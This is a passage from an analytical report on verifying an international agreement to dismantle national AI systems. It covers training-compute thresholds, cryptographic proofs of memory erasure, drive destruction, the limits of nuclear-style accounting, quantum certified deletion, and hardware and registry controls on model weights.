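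It is even harder to decide which military and intelligence systems to cover. Some weapons contain small models that do one job, such as recognising vehicles through a drone's camera. An agreement could exempt these because nobody could rebuild a national system from them. But a general model that plans operations or sorts intercepted messages may be the national system itself, or a fine-tuned copy on a closed network. Exempting all military sites would therefore give a state an obvious place to keep its national system.

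At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They point out that armies and intelligence agencies may own large clusters for work unrelated to AI. But *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse access to military data centres and classified research whether or not they have a secret project. One compromise might be to let inspectors confirm that a site's chips have too little memory to run a covered model, without seeing what the chips are running. This would not help at sites with thousands of AI chips, and both sides probably have such sites.

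For companies' models, the main difficulty is domestic law. Scher and colleagues would make each government responsible for its companies, and note that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also suggest that the US government could move chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. Ordering a company to delete its best models would go much further, since the weights may be its most valuable asset. Cloud providers may also store copies, and customers may have fine-tuned versions, so the duty to delete must cover them too.

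If the agreement bound only the United States and China, either could, without breaking it, leave a copy of its weights with a friendly government or use that government's system. Other countries have too much AI compute to ignore. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% elsewhere. The agreement could hold each power responsible for any covered model it can use, wherever the weights are. Its allies would still have to accept inspections, and some may see no reason to give up their own systems for a settlement between two larger powers.

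### How a fixed threshold weakens

A threshold in FLOP measures the compute used to train a model, not its abilities, and better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 / *f*^*t* after *t* years to keep out equally capable models. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The next table shows how long it would take before a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today could be trained within the draft's 10^24 limit, and how low the limit would have to be after three years to exclude the same abilities as it does now.

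| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 | Limit needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 4.6 × 10^20 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, and Scher and colleagues use 3-fold. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. Given this range, the limit in the draft might last from about a year to more than six years.

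The 13-fold figure measures a slightly different trend, the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated it for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

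These are prices for running models, not amounts of training compute, so the 13-fold row in the table is only an illustration. They bear more directly on how many chips a power can safely leave unregistered. If a task needs 1,000 H100e today and the requirement falls 13-fold a year, it will need about 77 H100e in one year and about 6 in two years, and 6 is well under the draft's limit of 16. The number of chips needed probably falls more slowly than this, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a given level of performance drops about 75-fold a year at first but less than 5-fold a year two years later.

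Much of the saving comes from replacing old models with new ones. A power that had hidden only old weights would miss that saving, though better software might still lower its costs somewhat. If the settlement ended new training, costs should fall more slowly for everyone. Falling costs pose the most serious problem when research and small training runs continue legally, or when a power trains in secret.

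Small projects may also benefit less from efficiency gains than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains may come from larger training runs, because some improvements help mainly at scale. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP might then see much slower progress than a 3-fold yearly average implies. This makes the rows of the table that assume fast progress less likely for a project of that size, but it doesn't rule out a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold in a single step.

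The proposed solution is to restrict research and lower the limits over time. The head of the agreement's technical body could cut a threshold immediately, but the cut would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. An automatic yearly reduction would avoid that veto, but it would soon make inspection much harder. If the limit on unregistered clusters also fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years.

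## Proving that a declared machine has been erased

Once an agreement settles which files each power must delete, inspectors have to check the machines that held them. A list of the files on a machine can't prove the deletion, because the owner controls the software that produces the list, and an ordinary delete command removes the reference to a file but leaves its contents on the drive. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier avoids both problems by filling the machine's memory with new data and then testing whether all of it is there. If the new data takes up all the space, no older data can remain.

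Cryptographers designed these proofs to clear malicious software from cheap networked devices, such as sensors. In a dismantlement, the verifier instead suspects the device's owner, who may have altered the hardware. The mathematics still applies, but some of the assumptions are harder to justify.

### Filling the memory with random data

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first such protocol in 2010. It has four steps:

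1. The verifier sends the device a random string as long as the device's whole memory.
2. The device stores the string, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The device calculates a short code from the string, using the last bits it received as the key, and returns the code.
4. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results.

The string has to be random so that the device cannot compress it. A device could reproduce a trillion zeros from a one-line program and keep its old files. The key comes last so that the device cannot process the string as it arrives and discard each part. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, point out that the original security argument was informal and left open which properties the code needs.

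Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, turned Perito and Tsudik's idea into a definition. A protocol achieves secure erasure if, at some point in every successful run, the device and the verifier both hold the same string, equal in length to the device's writable memory. The verifier therefore has to know how much writable memory the device has.

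Several later protocols use spot checks, in which the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the string. If a cheater reserves a fraction *f* of the memory for old data, it cannot store that share of the string, and it passes *r* checks with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*r*. A 500-gigabyte compressed model would take up a third of a server's 1.5 terabytes of memory, and eighteen checks would miss it less than once in a thousand attempts.

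Spreading the model over many servers does not help the cheater. Suppose *N* servers each hold an equal piece, and each undergoes *r* checks. The chance that they all pass is about (1 − 1/(3*N*))^(*rN*), which is never more than e^(−*r*/3). With 30 checks per server, that chance is below one in 20,000, however many servers hold the model.

### Generating the data on the device

Sending a string as long as the memory can be slow. In 2011 Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs proposed sending a short random seed and having the device generate the rest. The obvious danger is that the device keeps only the seed and regenerates each block when the verifier asks for it. Their protocol makes that slow by chaining the blocks together. Each block is the hash of its own position and several earlier blocks:

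label(*v*) = H(*v*, label(*p*₁), …, label(*p*ₖ))

Here *v* is the block's position, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the positions that feed into it, and H is the hash function. To recompute a label it has thrown away, a device needs the labels which that label depends on, and it may have to recompute those first. If the verifier chooses the pattern of links well, a device that has thrown away labels to save space must do a lot of calculation before it can answer.

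The protocol can provably erase the whole memory, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the memory's size. In tests by Gil-Pons and colleagues, a small microcontroller took 1.7 seconds to fill 8 kilobytes. If the time grew with the square of the memory's size, the same chip would need about two billion years for 1.5 terabytes, and a processor a million times faster would need about 2,000 years.

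In 2014, Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias reduced the computing needed to prove erasure, so that it grows only a little faster than the memory. But their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On a 1.5-terabyte server that is 48 gigabytes, and the rest could hold almost any compressed model.

### Isolation and its replacement by a time limit

All these protocols assume isolation, meaning that the device gets no outside help while the test runs. Without isolation they fail completely, because the device can forward the string to a second machine, leave its own memory untouched, and pass on the second machine's answers.

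Perito and Tsudik proposed enforcing isolation by jamming the radio signals of every other nearby device. Trujillo-Rasua objected that attackers can get around jamming, and that it may be illegal on some radio bands. He also proved that, under the usual assumptions of protocol analysis, no protocol is secure if the helper can be at any distance from the verifier, including zero. A secure protocol does exist if the helper must stay beyond some fixed distance, however small.

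Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, used that distance to set a time limit on replies. The device first fills its memory. The verifier then sends a series of short requests, each for one random block, and times every reply. A nearby device can look up the block and answer at once, but a distant helper's answer arrives later because the question and the answer both have to travel.

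The security definition is a game between a verifier and a cheater with two parts, a local device and a distant helper. The helper has unlimited memory and computing power and sees every earlier challenge. Before each round, it can load up to *M* bits of any data onto the device. The verifier then picks a random challenge, and the device must answer using only those bits. The cheater wins if every answer is right. A protocol is secure if no cheater has more than a small chance of winning when *M* is well below the size of the device's memory.

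Because each challenge is independent of the earlier ones, the helper gains nothing by changing the data between rounds. It can do no better than find the best *M* bits and keep them there, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of rounds. For the version that sends random data, their bound works out at roughly

P(cheater passes) ≤ (1 − *f* + 1/*w* + 1/*m*)^*r* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2^*w*

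where the memory has *m* blocks of *w* bits each and the cheater has held back a fraction *f*. The last term is negligible for blocks of ordinary size. With 8 kilobytes of memory in 256 blocks of 256 bits, 71 rounds reduce the chance of hiding a tenth of the memory to about one in a thousand.

Bursuc and colleagues also designed two versions that start from a short seed. Both link the labels in patterns that preserve long chains even after a cheating device has dropped many labels, so it cannot recompute a missing label before the deadline. A device can build the labels almost entirely within the space they will finally occupy, which matters because the test does not erase any extra working space the calculation needs.

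### Tests on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away acting as verifier over Bluetooth. They tried several hash functions and erased 2 kilobytes on two of the devices and up to 8 kilobytes on the third. The table gives total times in seconds with the fastest hash function for each case. Karame and Li's 2015 protocol was meant as a more efficient revision of Perito and Tsudik's.

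| Protocol | Memory erased | Needs isolation | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | All, without a formal proof | Yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | All, without a formal proof | Yes | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | All | Yes | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | Yes | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Timed replies, random data | 90% | No | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
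| Timed replies, seed | 90% | No | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Timed replies, seed, lighter version | 90% | No | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best on every device. Sending random data was quick on the two devices with a simple Bluetooth module but slow on the CC2652, whose built-in Bluetooth added more delay to every message. The 2011 protocol did well because the memories were so small, even though its computation grows with the square of memory size. Some of the quickest FR5994 times depended on an unpublished hash function whose security nobody has studied thoroughly. With the next fastest hash function, the 2011 protocol took 15.7 seconds on that device instead of 3.2.

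The 90% figure is for 71 timed rounds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of rounds, which Gil-Pons and colleagues considered inefficient over Bluetooth. Data-centre networks are far faster, so the extra rounds should be a minor problem for AI servers.

The experiment erased only a fixed block of memory on each device, because the erasing program itself needs some of the memory. On the CC2652, the fastest hash function that ran purely in software took up about 21 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the block it was erasing. Large machines have the same problem, but the program takes up a much smaller share of their memory.

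### How long an AI server would take

For example, a server with eight accelerators, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has 1,536 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The verifier could fill this memory with random data in about two minutes over a link that carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second. Filling a petabyte of storage over the same link would take about 22 hours.

Many servers have to be full at the same moment, because otherwise the owner could move the old data between servers ahead of the test. Filling 10,000 such servers one after another through a single link would take two weeks. The verifier could use more links, or send each server a seed so that they all generate their data at once.

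samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports tests of the seed method for the engineering firm Amodo Design, which wants to use it for checking what AI data centres are running. A first version on a 2-gigabyte Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, erased more than 1,900 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. The team then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

Most of the labels are used only to calculate other labels, because the device could recompute them too easily for them to serve as a test. Filling 130 gibibytes took about 4.4 billion usable labels, but the server had to calculate 9.1 trillion labels to get them, about 2,000 times as many. At 40.9 million hashes a second, that takes 61 hours.

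Dividing the memory into many small chains cuts the time sharply, because shorter chains need less scaffolding. But the chains must be long enough that recomputing a missing label takes longer than the deadline. The team assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor could do 40,900 hashes, and chose chains that would require at least 65,536. Scaling up from the H200 tests, they estimated that this would take 43 minutes for the volatile memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. The safety margin is only 1.6-fold, so an owner who had secretly added faster hashing hardware might be able to recompute missing labels before the deadline.

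Drives were much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second slowed down after about 12 gibibytes and averaged 160 mebibytes a second. Filling it took more than an hour and a half. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours to fill. Using better drives or writing to several at once should shorten this.

### Timing replies inside a data centre

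A one-millisecond deadline is a conservative guard against recomputation, but it leaves time for another machine to help. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a machine up to 100 kilometres away could in principle receive the question and send back the answer, and one in the next rack would have ample time.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses much tighter timing. The system it describes is being designed to check AI use under an agreement between rivals, not to verify dismantlement. One optional part is memory pinging, in which a probe requests data that a server should be holding and measures the delay. Reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, and fetching the data from another server over a fast data-centre network adds 1 to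 2 microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, random variation in timing is perhaps a tenth of that added delay, so the difference should be detectable.

Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's in this way. Most related methods need a probe very close to the memory, so each server might need its own. It is also unclear how the probe would report to the verifier without giving either side a way to tamper with the result.

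A server that is about to be erased no longer has to serve customers, so inspectors can unplug its network cables and test it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Isolating a server on a bench is much easier than isolating thousands of wireless sensors in the field, so the older protocols that depend on isolation may be good enough. Precise timing would matter mainly for machines that stay connected.

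Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested the memory of an AI chip by placing 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, and asking at random moments for a calculation that had to read through the data. The reply came more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the data was in the chip's own memory than when the chip had to fetch it from the host computer. Running a 72-billion-weight language model on the same chip pushed some of the test data out, which they could detect from the delay.

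The results are encouraging, but the test does not prove erasure. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often it gives false alarms or misses a violation, and they describe the results as statistical indicators, not cryptographic proof. The 20 gigabytes left free could hold a model of 40 billion weights at half a byte each. They also use small rounding differences to identify the type of chip that did the calculation. This rules out help from other types of chip, but not from a second H100. They accept that risk for monitoring, but in a dismantlement a cheating owner might have a second H100.

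Future hardware could make such checks simpler. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source component underneath an AI chip's memory that would monitor the memory's traffic and certify a snapshot of its contents. Existing chips don't have this component, but it might suit new chips built for a joint successor.

### Memory that the test does not reach

A proof of erasure covers the memory that the verifier knows about and can write to, but flash drives contain more than that. *Security of IoT Device* (Ahn and Lee, 2022) explains that flash memory generally cannot overwrite data in place. When a computer updates a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old block as invalid, but the old contents remain until the controller erases them. The controller also moves data around so that all blocks wear evenly, and it keeps spare blocks that the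 user cannot address. The TRIM command tells the drive which data it may erase, but manufacturers have reason to make erasures infrequent because each one slightly wears the memory.

Filling the visible part of a drive that has spare capacity can leave old data in the spare part. A 15-terabyte drive that keeps 7% extra has about one terabyte out of reach, enough for two compressed copies of a trillion-weight model. Ahn and Lee, writing about hackers, note that somebody who controls the drive's controller can read those spare blocks fairly easily. An owner in a dismantlement has even better access than a hacker, and could also install firmware, the drive's built-in software, that understates the drive's capacity.

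Other parts of a server hold data too. Network switches have their own memory, and small chips on the circuit boards store firmware. Drivers and the erasing program must also stay in place during the test. samdorey expects to get the part that cannot be wiped below one gibibyte per system. Unlike data hidden in the tested area, data hidden there can add up across machines, because random checks never cover that part. About 470 systems with one gibibyte each could hold a 500-gigabyte model in pieces.

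Inspectors can reduce the risk that a machine secretly keeps data by cutting its power, because the main memory of computers and AI chips loses its contents soon afterwards. They can then reload the firmware from copies they have examined. But they would also have to establish that the hardware contains nothing unexpected, and Cankaya is pessimistic about certifying this for complicated chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Hiding terabytes of storage should be much harder than hiding a small flaw, because storage takes up space, and inspectors could open a random sample of machines and count the memory chips.

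Swapping a component is simpler than altering one. An owner could replace the drive that holds the weights with a blank one before the inspection, and the blank drive would pass every test. The protocols do not protect against this. Those of Bursuc and colleagues do not identify the device being tested, so the verifier has to do so by other means, such as looking at it. An agreement would need serial numbers, seals and continuous surveillance from the day of the declaration, and even these could not reveal a copy of the weights made earlier.

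### Sanitisation standards and physical destruction

Organisations dispose of old storage all the time, and there are established standards for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its main guidelines, SP 800-88, in September 2025. They describe three levels of treatment:

- **Clear** uses ordinary commands to overwrite the storage that a user can address, and protects against simple recovery tools.
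- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, for instance by using the drive's built-in erase functions.
- **Destroy** does the same and leaves the device unusable, for example by incinerating it.

Overwriting is the least reliable of these methods on modern drives. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (Shang, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) cites an estimate that it can leave 4% to 75% of the data on a solid-state drive. An older US military standard recommends at least three passes, which can take more than 3.6 hours for 500 gigabytes. Encrypting the data and deleting the key is far quicker, and the guidelines accept it as a form of purging under certain conditions.

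All these standards assume that the owner wants the data gone and that the threat is a stranger who later picks up the drive. In a dismantlement, the stranger is the inspector, and the owner may want the data to survive. A certificate from the owner that it has followed the procedure is then worth very little. Deleting a key is especially weak evidence, because a key is usually 32 bytes long and the owner could have written it on a piece of paper. (Quantum certified deletion is an attempt to solve this kind of problem, but it does not apply to weights already sitting on ordinary drives.)

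Destroying a drive requires much less trust in its owner than erasing it. Inspectors can match the drive's serial number to the declaration and watch it go into a furnace, along with its spare blocks and any altered firmware or hidden chips. They do not need to set deadlines, isolate the drive or know its true capacity. Destruction does not solve the problem of swapped drives, but neither does any other method.

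The most dependable way to erase weights from declared machines is probably to destroy every drive, cut the power to everything else, and replace the small chips that hold firmware. The accelerators, usually the expensive part, could be kept to run the joint successor. Proofs of secure erasure would be more useful where the parties want to keep the storage, or where inspectors need to wipe working machines repeatedly.

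The drives may also hold the training logs that inspectors need to establish how much compute went into each model, so somebody would have to copy the logs before destroying the drives. Inspectors would then have to check the copies, because someone could easily hide two terabytes of weights in a large archive of logs.

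## Why erasing one copy does not show that no others exist

If inspectors watch every declared drive go into a furnace, they know that those drives no longer hold the model. But verifying the settlement requires showing that no machine anywhere under the power's control holds it. Better erasure proofs cannot show this, because they cover only the devices in front of the inspectors.

Erasure is also weak evidence of honesty. An honest power would pass the test, and so would a power with a spare copy in a vault, which loses nothing by destroying the others. Since both would pass, the result should not change the verifier's estimate, *q*, of the chance that a hidden copy exists. A search can change it. If the search would find a hidden copy with probability *s* and finds nothing, the estimate falls to

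*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

With *q* at 30% and *s* at 50%, the estimate drops to about 18%. With *s* at 1%, it drops only to 29.8%. A search for one small drive in a large country is probably closer to the second case.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Even if it gives a credible account of what one team did, it will struggle to show that no other team exists. The paper lists three ways inspectors cope with this. They start from declared sites and objects, where the claims are concrete. They search separately for omissions and inconsistencies. And where an activity needs an input that exists in a known, finite quantity, they account for as much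 of it as possible, which limits how much a cheat could be using.

Inspectors can account for chips fairly well because the supply is finite. If a country has a million chips and inspectors have counted 990,000, at most 10,000 are missing, provided that nobody is secretly making more. This method fails for weights because there is no fixed number of copies to check the count against.

Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify rules for AI data centres after a few years of serious work, and that they can already verify agreements to pool resources. One of their examples of pooling is developing the riskiest AI only in a single project, which comes close to a joint successor. They consider pooling verifiable because members can see what a shared institution does with its resources, but that would not reveal an old model that a member had kept at home.

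### How small a copy is

Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has a trillion weights and takes up 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight, according to the software developer Willison in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025). Its successor a year later had 2.8 trillion weights but took up only 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight, as Willison recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

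Samsung sells a hand-sized portable drive that holds up to 8 terabytes and transfers up to 460 megabytes a second. It could hold five copies of Kimi K3, and making one copy would take about an hour.

Because a model is so easy to copy, a power can hide several copies, which makes its cheating easier to detect but the model harder to eliminate. Suppose it hides five drives in different places, each holding a copy, and inspectors have an independent 10% chance of finding each drive. They would find at least one drive 41% of the time, but all five only once in 100,000 attempts. A power would therefore keep one copy if it mainly feared exposure and several if it mainly feared losing the model.

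### Why nuclear accounting does not carry over

Nuclear inspectors also look for small objects in large countries, but their material obeys rules that data does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines a "significant quantity" in its 2022 safeguards glossary as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At each plant, inspectors want to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing between one stocktaking and the next. The basic calculation is

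unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount unaccounted for rises by 8 kilograms unless they conceal the loss. The glossary lists ways to do this, such as falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, or borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Someone who copies a set of model weights needs none of these methods, because the original stays in place and the accounts still balance.

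Destroying a copy of an AI model also achieves less than destroying nuclear material. An owner who destroys nine of ten copies of a model is as capable as before, whereas each kilogram of nuclear material destroyed reduces the owner's stock, and replacing it takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Safeguards on nuclear material can end once it has been used up or diluted beyond practical recovery.

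Inspectors of nuclear plants also usually have some time before stolen material can be used in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that turning it into metal weapon components takes 7 to 10 days if it is already plutonium metal, and 3 to 12 months if it is low-enriched uranium. Stolen model weights need no conversion, although their holder needs chips to run them.

The nuclear thresholds are disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, at about 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors would then need much more precise measurements, but they would still be measuring a stock that shrinks when someone takes material from it. For model weights, the significant quantity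 is one copy, and someone can make that copy while leaving the original intact.

The IAEA states that it, too, cannot give absolute assurance that nothing has been left undeclared. For a state that accepts its fullest inspection rules, it can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use if a broad evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. This inference is reasonable for plutonium because making it secretly requires large facilities and often leaves traces that inspectors can sample. Finding no sign of a hidden drive holding a copy of an AI system is much weaker evidence that none exists.

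### Quantum certified deletion

Cryptographers can prove that someone has given up a piece of data, but only if that person received it in quantum form. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, illustrate the aim with a locked safe. A recipient who never had the key and returns the safe unopened cannot read its contents later, even if the key becomes public. With an ordinary encrypted file, the recipient can keep a copy and read it once the key becomes available.

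Their scheme uses qubits, the basic units of quantum information. A sender can write a 0 or a 1 into a qubit in either of two ways, the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Reading the qubit in the basis the sender used gives the right bit. Reading it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit in order to try both. The protocol then runs as follows:

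1. The sender writes random bits into a series of qubits, choosing the basis for each at random.
2. The sender hashes the bits written in the computational basis and uses the result, with another secret random string, to mask the message. The recipient gets the qubits and the masked message, but not the list of bases.
3. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, which are ordinary bits.
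4. The sender checks the results for the qubits written in the Hadamard basis, and accepts the deletion if they match.

An honest recipient gets every checked bit right, and the same measurement destroys the bits needed to unmask the message. A cheat wants to read only the qubits that hold those bits in the computational basis, but doesn't know which they are. If the cheat reads *k* qubits that way, each has an even chance of being one the sender checks, and the cheat's answer for a checked qubit is wrong half the time. Without noise in the equipment, the cheat passes with probability (3/4)^*k*, which is below one in a thousand for 25 qubits.

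A security proof has to cover cleverer strategies too, including ones that keep some quantum information for later. Broadbent and Islam rely on an uncertainty relation of this form, leaving out a small allowance for failure:

H_min(*X* | *E*) + H_max(*Z* | *Z*′) ≥ *n*

Here *n* is the number of qubits, *X* is the string the sender would get by measuring them all in the computational basis, and *Z* is the string from the Hadamard basis. *Z*′ is the recipient's certificate, and *E* is whatever a cheat has kept. The first term measures how hard it is to guess *X* from *E*. The second measures how much information about *Z* is missing from the certificate. An accurate certificate makes the second term small, so the first must be close to *n*, and the cheat has almost no chance of guessing *X*.

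The sender must not reveal the key until after the certificate arrives. A recipient with both the key and the qubits could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid certificate. This is a serious restriction for AI, because anyone who decrypts a model to run it in the ordinary way can keep the decrypted version.

*Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) later extended the idea to public-key encryption and to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Under these schemes, once a certificate passes, the data stays hidden even from someone with unlimited computing power. A server could process data it cannot read and then prove that it has deleted it, although the paper's proof assumes that the server behaves honestly while it computes.

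Other schemes produce certificates that anyone can check, which would suit a treaty with several parties. *Publicly-Verifiable Deletion via Target-Collapsing Functions* (2023) also describes secure software leasing, perhaps the closest thing in cryptography to giving up a model, in which a user returns a quantum-encoded program and the owner verifies the return.

The number of qubits needed has also fallen. Earlier schemes that met the usual security definition without idealised assumptions needed many qubits for each bit of data. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to close to one qubit per bit for long messages, and to four for software leasing. Kimi K2 contains about 7.7 trillion bits, so it would need nearly 8 trillion qubits, or about 31 trillion under the leasing scheme. The holder would have to keep them undisturbed until deletion, which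 is far beyond the capability of any existing quantum memory.

Better hardware would not make the method work for today's national systems. An owner could copy existing weights from a drive into qubits, delete the qubits with a perfect certificate, and keep the drive. Chung and colleagues say that deletion of ordinary data cannot be proved, because its holder can copy it any number of times. Quantum deletion schemes protect a sender from a recipient who has not yet been able to read the data. In a dismantlement, the party that must prove deletion trained the model and has always had full access to it.

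### What the parties could arrange before training starts

Ordinary encryption can achieve something similar if trusted hardware holds the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. The proposal is meant to enforce rules on how chips are used, but it could also help with a later dismantlement.

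Destroying the keys would disable every encrypted copy at once, including copies on drives that nobody knows about. This would prove more than ordinary key deletion only if the hardware generated the key internally and never released it in readable form, so that the owner could not have kept a copy. Inspectors would then need to account for the devices that hold keys, which they can count and destroy in a furnace.

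One compromised device is enough to release the weights. If each of *n* devices independently has a chance *e* of leaking its key, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in 100,000, this is about 0.1% for 100 devices and nearly 10% for 10,000. Serving a model to the public may take thousands of devices, so wide use makes reliable dismantlement harder.

A state would also be guarding hardware that it might itself want to tamper with. Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a great power undermines any control built into hardware, and advise assuming that a system has weaknesses unless experts have scrutinised it for years or decades. Joint custody of the devices might therefore matter as much as their design. Harack and colleagues also sketch a speculative device whose enclosure material acts as the key, so cutting into it destroys the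 key, but they do not know whether such an enclosure would survive ordinary wear. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their own design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Encrypted copies also remain after their keys are gone. Bartusek and Khurana point out that a holder can keep an encrypted file until someone breaks the encryption. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers reduces this risk. Harack and colleagues note that such schemes exist, though most systems still use older ones.

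A second arrangement is to restrict how much data can leave a site. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the measures that have to start early, and they suggest narrow network links between groups of chips to hamper large training runs. Harack and colleagues, citing their calculations, give 1 megabit a second as an example of how narrow the links might need to be. At that speed, sending out Kimi K3 would take 144 days, and sending out a 500-gigabyte compressed model would take 46. A hundred such links together could send Kimi K3 in a day and a half, so the limit would have to cover the site as a whole. Guards would also have to search people for drives.

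Records can help inspectors follow the copies that remain inside. Harack and colleagues describe a model registry that lists each model's fingerprint, creator, test results and the compute used to make it. The agreement could add a log of every copy, with its location and deletion date. They also outline a test in which a chip must answer a question within about 50 milliseconds, which is too little time to load the model from elsewhere. No one has yet designed a suitable question. The test could confirm where declared copies are running, but it would not find copies in storage.

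The fingerprint could be the file's hash, from which nobody can in practice reconstruct the weights. If a power hands over the hashes of its models before inspections begin, a trusted machine can hash each file just before it is destroyed and confirm that it is the declared model and not a decoy.

Each of these measures depends on what happened before the agreement.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could conclude | What it assumes about the past |
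|---|---|---|
| Keys held in hardware | Destroying the key devices disables every encrypted copy | The weights never left the enclosures unencrypted |
| Limits on data leaving a site | Nobody sent out a full copy over the network | The limits applied from the first checkpoint worth stealing |
| Log of copies | The owner erased every recorded copy | The log began before the first copy, and nobody could bypass it |
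| Hashes | The destroyed file is the declared model | The owner gave the hash of the real model, but earlier copies may exist |

The first three assumptions probably do not hold for today's national systems, because their developers trained them without such controls. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data protection, treats handing over weights as a release that nobody can withdraw, even when they go to a single known partner. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider or ally that once received a readable copy may still have it.

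The controls would still be worth adopting before any settlement is in sight. If both powers applied them to every new model, their newest systems would eventually have a complete history, and any untracked copies would be of older models.

### Copies the owner does not know about

A power can in good faith declare every copy of a model it knows about and still miss a stolen one. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft unless its monitoring catches the transfer. It can then erase every declared copy while a criminal group or another government keeps one.

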